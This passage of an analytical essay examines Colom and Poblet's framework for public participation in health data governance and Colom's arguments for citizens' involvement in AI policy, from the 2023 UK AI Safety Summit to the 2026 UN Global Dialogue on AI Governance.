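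Patients have a more regular place in the stakeholder forum that the regulation introduces. The French Ministry of Health planned to have its forum running by early 2026, with patients and users alongside researchers, hospitals and industry. The forum is meant to help set priorities for data collection and clarify security rules. Patient representatives know the health system and can follow an issue for years, which a jury member can't easily do. But they represent people who have organised, and the forum will also include companies that want the data.

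Patient associations are also preparing independently. France Assos Santé (2026), the federation of French patient associations, published a summary of its second meeting on health data, held in December 2025. Representatives of CNIL and the ministry's digital delegation spoke at the end. The federation plans more such meetings, which inform associations and let them voice their views but give them no formal role in granting permits.

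In *Realising the potential of non-traditional data for research in Europe*, Verhulst (2026) proposes building social licence into the governance of European data and extending the European Health Data Space (EHDS) to cover the wider causes of ill health. The extension would make social licence more pressing, because it would bring in data that people may not think of as medical. Verhulst co-founded The Data Tank, where Colom works, so his support for social licence does not independently confirm her view.

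### How useful is the framework?

Colom and Poblet's framework has three scales and five stages, which give 15 combinations. Including the five models of democracy they mention raises the total to 75, before considering the data, the instrument or the participants. They advise looking for the intersections where participation is most needed and most likely to work, but they do not rank them. A hospital that can fund only one exercise a year would learn from the framework what it was leaving out, but would still have to decide which combination to address.

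Colom and Poblet might reasonably reply that a ranking would defeat the purpose, since the right choice depends on the case. A framework can still offer a method for choosing without fixing the answer. The OECD recommends fast approval for uses with low privacy risk and high benefit. An access body could, conversely, reserve deliberation for uses with high risk or disputed benefit, such as the sale of a product developed from genetic data.

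The choice of dimensions is also open to question. Colom and Poblet acknowledge that they took the six from their own earlier work, including the 2023 review of public attitudes, rather than from a systematic comparison of frameworks. They cite four sets of principles to support the general case for participation but do not analyse their content. The CARE principles for Indigenous data and the Māori Data Governance Model support collective authority over data. The FAIR principles offer much weaker support because they are about making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, not about who should decide how data are reused.

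The most important omission from the six dimensions is power. Colom and Poblet discuss it under models of democracy and accept that it could be a separate dimension. They cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which ranks arrangements by how much control citizens have, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2021 framework for participatory data stewardship as an application of it. The framework, which is not Colom's work, sorts ways of involving people in decisions about how organisations collect, manage and use data, from informing people to empowering them.

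Colom and Poblet take from it the question of how much influence participants have, and add others about data, rules, scale and timing. These additions could obscure the original question. A ministry could consult the right patients about the right data at every stage and ignore them each time. Including power as a separate dimension would make that failure visible.

Colom and Poblet say they still need to develop ways of evaluating participation and build case studies of the framework in use. The French committee can't serve as one of these case studies, because the delegation designed it without the framework. A fair trial would compare an access body that used the six dimensions to plan its public involvement with one that simply held a well-run jury, to see whether the first reached people or identified problems that the second missed.

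## The case for a public role in AI policy, from Britain to the United Nations

Ministers need a reason to involve the public before a framework for planning participation is much use to them. Colom has given her reasons for public involvement in the 2023 review, a press statement, two podcast interviews and an article written with Tim Davies. Davies is research director of Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. She has not presented her reasons as a single argument, but they amount to five claims, some much better supported than others.

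### Legitimacy

UKAuthority quoted Colom in 2023 as saying that nobody can legitimately make decisions about AI without hearing from the people it affects most. In *The Public and AI*, a Scottish AI Alliance podcast from the same autumn, she described this as the founding principle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, where she then worked. In a 2025 article written after she had left the institute, she and Davies argue that democratic governance is about how power over decisions is distributed, and that people who live with AI therefore need to be part of the process.

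This is a moral claim, and no survey can prove it, because people can want a say in a decision without being entitled to one. The review does provide evidence that people want a say. In a public dialogue for the NHS AI Lab, participants wanted their views to get the same consideration as those of other stakeholders. Scottish children aged 7 to 11 wanted a say over AI systems built with data about them.

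In late 2024, Colom said on defn, a podcast for programmers, that representative democracy might be the least bad system but was no longer good enough. She said industries lobby politicians, and elections every four or five years discourage them from difficult policies, with the climate as her main example. Her argument addresses a possible objection from ministers that voters have already given elected politicians the authority to decide.

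Those are real faults in elections, but nobody elects a citizens' jury or can vote it out. This matters less if the jury only advises. The method Colom favours also doesn't match her principle, because the people most affected by a welfare algorithm are claimants, while a mini-public reflects the whole population. Field Reid and colleagues suggest linked events for groups who are less likely to attend, much like the community groups that met alongside the Biometrics Council.

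### Knowledge from experience

Colom also argues that people affected by AI know things that experts don't. On defn, she mentioned algorithms for benefits and other social services in the UK, the Netherlands and Australia that had done serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments. People who receive demands for money they don't owe may spot the error before the agency does. They could report it through a complaint or a court case, so participation adds most if officials ask people like them before the system starts.

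A project in English schools is a better example of experience affecting policy. In 2025 the Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions of generative AI, which teachers ran with a toolkit. More than 1,000 students contributed over six weeks, and many stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) credits the students with changes to the government's standards for generative AI in schools. He doesn't specify the changes, and he presents the project as part of his own organisation's work.

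### Trust

The third claim is that ignoring the public reduces trust. On the Scottish podcast, Colom gave the example of a study of contact-tracing apps during the pandemic, in which some participants distrusted central government partly because they felt it had ignored citizens and experts. This is their own explanation, and the study made no comparison with a government that had listened. The failure of care.data, the scheme for English GPs' records, is stronger evidence that a policy can fail because it neglects public opinion.

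However, trust is an awkward aim for a participation exercise. Field Reid and colleagues warn that people trying to build it often expect the public to be more trusting, when institutions should be more trustworthy. A well-run jury could even reduce trust by teaching its members about risks they hadn't heard of. A minister who had commissioned the jury to win support would see that as a failure, but Colom presumably wouldn't.

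### Deliberation as well as polls

Colom told the Scottish AI Alliance that complex issues need in-depth involvement and "not only surveys and polls". The review reserves such involvement for policies that affect many parts of people's lives, rather than narrow technical questions. It cites a report by the research institute Data & Society that recommends in-depth engagement on access to government benefits, biometric and health data, surveillance, and applications that raise new ethical problems, such as self-driving cars. Governments need some way to choose which issues get this treatment because they could not hold a jury on every piece of software they buy.

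On defn, she criticised governments that claim to have consulted people by scraping social media. She called this the opposite of participation, because officials draw their own conclusions from things people said for other purposes.

Octavia Field Reid, then named Reeve, points out in *Bringing the public into AI policy decision making* that officials prefer surveys because they answer to parliaments, courts and the media, and so want evidence they can attribute to a particular population. A citizens' jury can't supply that, but Colom's phrase "not only" allows for both surveys and juries.

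### Tokenistic participation

Finally, Colom claims that participation must be tied to the decision. Otherwise it is tokenistic, meaning that officials involve the public for show, with no real effect. Field Reid and colleagues describe the typical case as a stamp of approval for a decision that officials have largely made already. Critics call this participation washing or citizenwashing.

There is plenty of evidence that public involvement often has little effect. Petit and Oleart have accused the EU of citizenwashing in its citizens' panels on virtual worlds and AI. A review of 80 participatory AI projects found that participants had little real power over decisions. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three governments' calls for public comment on AI:

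| Country | Submissions | Open for | What officials did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (2023) | 510 | About nine weeks | Published a response that linked concerns to actions, including a temporary expert advisory group |
| United States (2024) | 326 | About five weeks | Said they had "listened to concerns", without saying which |
| Colombia (2024) | 73 | Nine days | Published the final document six days later, with the same structure and content as the draft |

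Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which also held roundtables and a virtual town hall and could cite an action it had taken as a result. Colombia's science ministry told them it had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final document did not highlight any changes.

All three exercises were open calls for comment, which tend to attract people who already follow the subject. In Colombia, academics sent more than half the responses. The study therefore can't show that governments would ignore a citizens' jury. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate is closer to the kind of process Colom recommends. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met over seven sessions and produced 149 proposals. The president had promised to submit the proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or for direct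 implementation. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, reports that the government did not implement most of them in their original form, and that its 2021 climate law weakened several important ones.

Colom has no reply on record to Petit and Oleart, but in the 2023 review Field Reid and colleagues concede much of the general criticism. They accept that deliberative processes have not always succeeded, and say that one reason is governments' lack of commitment to the recommendations. They propose making participation a regular part of government, and point to permanent or recurring arrangements in Ostbelgien (the German-speaking part of Belgium), Paris, Bogotá and the London borough of Newham.

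But a lack of political will caused the problem, and this remedy depends on that same will. The French president publicly committed in advance, and that still wasn't enough. A legal duty to give a reasoned response to each recommendation would be harder to escape, although a government could comply and still reject them all.

Companies are a further problem because they make many of the important decisions about AI. When the defn hosts asked how to make them listen, Colom suggested that public bodies could require testing and assessment before buying a system. She also mentioned organised workers, the academic Isabelle Ferreras's work on democracy within firms, and guidelines on participation that she had helped a Partnership on AI task force write for the private sector. She admitted that hoping to persuade companies of the benefits might sound naive. Procurement rules look the most promising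 of these, since a council can refuse to buy, but they don't cover products that companies sell directly to consumers.

### Expertise and speed

Ter-Minassian argues for combining expert and public input in AI policy, but first sets out the case for leaving it to experts. Scientists establish facts by testing them, so a vote can't settle whether a system is reliable. Exaggerated fears and hopes about AI may mislead the public. The technology also moves faster than democratic procedures, and some decisions can't wait.

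On defn, Colom described the usual reaction to public participation as "the public don't know" and "it's too complex to explain". Her answer to this argument from expertise was that members of a mini-public learn about the subject before they deliberate, and that people have nuanced views once they have had a chance to learn. This also partly addresses concerns about misinformation, because jury members can question specialists about what they have read.

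A few days of learning can prepare a jury to discuss how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, questions that technical knowledge alone can't answer. It won't enable them to judge whether a safety test is technically sound. Ter-Minassian similarly argues that many decisions on AI are about social effects that anyone can understand. Experts can still steer the discussion. Members of the French climate convention sometimes felt that experts were doing this, especially when expert advice conflicted with what members wanted.

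Colom says less about speed. Discussing regulation on defn, she acknowledged that governments were struggling to keep up with AI and called for more auditing and evaluation throughout a system's life. But she has not responded on record to the worry that deliberation would slow governments down further. Short exercises are possible, and the English classroom discussions took only six weeks. Colombia's consultation was much quicker still and left officials six days to consider the comments. A standing jury like the one she and Poblet propose for health data would save recruitment time, but its members would still need to learn about each new issue.

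### The 2023 AI Safety Summit

The UK government invited other governments, leading AI companies and research experts to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to discuss the risks of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. Colom told the Scottish AI Alliance that the voices of the public and civil society were largely missing from the discussion before the summit. With little time available, she and her colleagues decided it would be most useful to bring together existing evidence, which became the 2023 review. The institute also organised a panel on public voice at the AI Fringe, a separate event that set out to widen the discussion beyond frontier AI.

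Field Reid and colleagues use "safety" broadly in their review. They note that the term has no agreed definition, and compare AI with medicines, air travel and food, where safety measures exist so that the public can trust what they use. On this view, a hiring system that discriminates against disabled applicants is a safety problem as much as a model that could help someone make a weapon. A regulator responsible for safety in this sense would have a harder job, because auditing a hiring system and testing a model for dangerous abilities require different skills. Field Reid and colleagues also acknowledge that the studies they reviewed did not necessarily ask about safety, so their evidence can't establish what the public would include in it.

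On the Scottish podcast, Colom described a debate over whether to focus on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, or on "the actual risks that are already happening". A year later she advised defn's listeners to forget about robots and science fiction. She said the real harms were the water and energy that AI consumes and the biased algorithms that affect people's access to services and jobs.

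These remarks show which harms she thinks deserve attention first. She does not say in either interview how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, or whether governments should prepare for one. Public participation would not necessarily favour her priorities. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so a jury free to set its own agenda might well include that risk.

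Alongside the summit, Davies led a small experiment called the People's Panel on AI. Over four days, members of the public followed webcasts from the summit, attended fringe events, questioned experts who had taken part and wrote recommendations. They had no formal place in the summit. Davies and Colom later tried to secure a formal place for citizens at the United Nations.

### The proposals for the United Nations

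The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other stakeholders. An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accompanies it, much as a scientific panel informs the UN's climate summits (COPs). Shortly after the launch, Davies and Colom (2025) made two proposals in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*.

The first was for the Scientific Panel to cover AI's social and environmental impacts and public attitudes to it, and to include members who know about these subjects. The panel could invite research on public attitudes, report the robust findings and encourage work to fill the gaps. Davies and Colom cite the Public Voices in AI evidence review, which found studies of mixed quality and too little research on marginalised groups.

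Their second proposal was a standing mechanism to bring citizens' voices into the Dialogue's meetings. They mention four of the five approaches to global deliberation in a 2024 report co-written by Davies. Organisers could use collective intelligence tools, which gather and combine views from large numbers of people online. They could hold distributed dialogues, in which local groups discuss common questions and send in their conclusions. A group of citizens could review a global meeting, much as the People's Panel did in 2023, or citizen rapporteurs could join the discussions in the room. The 2023 review had already suggested a global assembly or similar permanent citizens' body on AI.

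The model for that assembly was the 2021 Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis. According to the independent evaluation that Field Reid and colleagues quote, it became "a potential player in global climate governance" but had difficulty influencing institutions. They conclude that such assemblies must be connected to the bodies that make decisions. A later global assembly, linked to the COP30 climate summit in Brazil, brought together 100 people, chosen by lot, for more than 40 hours of learning. Davies says its organisers worked with the Brazilian government and that it produced policy recommendations, but does not say what the summit did with them.

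Davies and Colom warn that AI summits may fail, as climate summits have, unless they involve people with experience of the problem. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because governments at climate summits have also disagreed for decades about money and fossil fuels, and a citizens' assembly would not remove those disagreements.

They also want to move from "performative consultations to shared decision-making", but none of the four approaches they mention would give citizens a share in a decision. The Dialogue cannot bind governments, so it has few decisions for citizens to share. By Colom's own standard, a permanent place for citizens there could be tokenistic unless it changed what governments discussed or did afterwards.

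Davies and Colom write that companies could help pay for citizens' input to the UN, but they also warn that this risks co-option. They mention an online dialogue on AI agents that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab was planning with several companies, involving thousands of people in the United States and India. A company that funds a deliberation could influence the question, for instance by asking how people want AI agents to behave but not whether they want them. Davies and Colom do not propose specific safeguards.

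### The Dialogue of July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it had more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. The United States either did not take part or played only a minor role.

The meeting partly fulfilled the first proposal. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that AI's effects on human rights, social systems and the environment featured throughout the Scientific Panel's preliminary report and in some of the side sessions. Davies and Colom deserve little credit for this, because many civil society groups had raised the same issues, and the General Assembly resolution that set up the Dialogue already listed AI's social, economic, ethical and cultural implications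 among its themes.

Public attitudes seem to have received less attention. In his May 2026 submission, Davies still asked for the panel to address gaps in the evidence on them. Neither CADE nor Aneja and Gupta mention the subject in their accounts of the Dialogue.

They don't mention a standing mechanism for citizens either. The co-chairs did consult widely beforehand. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than any other type of stakeholder. But these were organised groups, and a farmer or truck driver who belonged to no such group would have had little chance to take part. In August, Aneja and Gupta were still calling for formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and findings. They also pointed out that the Dialogue cannot enforce anything.

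Campaigners presented a more detailed version of the second proposal at an official side event. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a white paper by Davies, Field Reid, Susan Oman and R. Wilson, proposes that the leaders of global AI governance create "docking points", places in the official process where they would have to consider the results of public deliberation. It also proposes that funders pay for community assemblies and for the institutions that would connect them to global meetings. Colom is not one of the paper's authors, though its arguments overlap with hers.

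The four authors argue that participation can break deadlock between governments and companies. The 2021 Global Assembly, which struggled to influence institutions, gives little support to that claim. The accompanying PAVE Case Book covers over 80 participatory and deliberative exercises on AI, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Public deliberation on AI is therefore feasible in many countries, but these totals don't measure how many of the exercises changed a decision.

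A proposal from the Geneva meeting may help the campaign. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives on AI governance. Davies had suggested in May that such an arrangement could include a citizens' track, with assemblies around the world reporting to the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.
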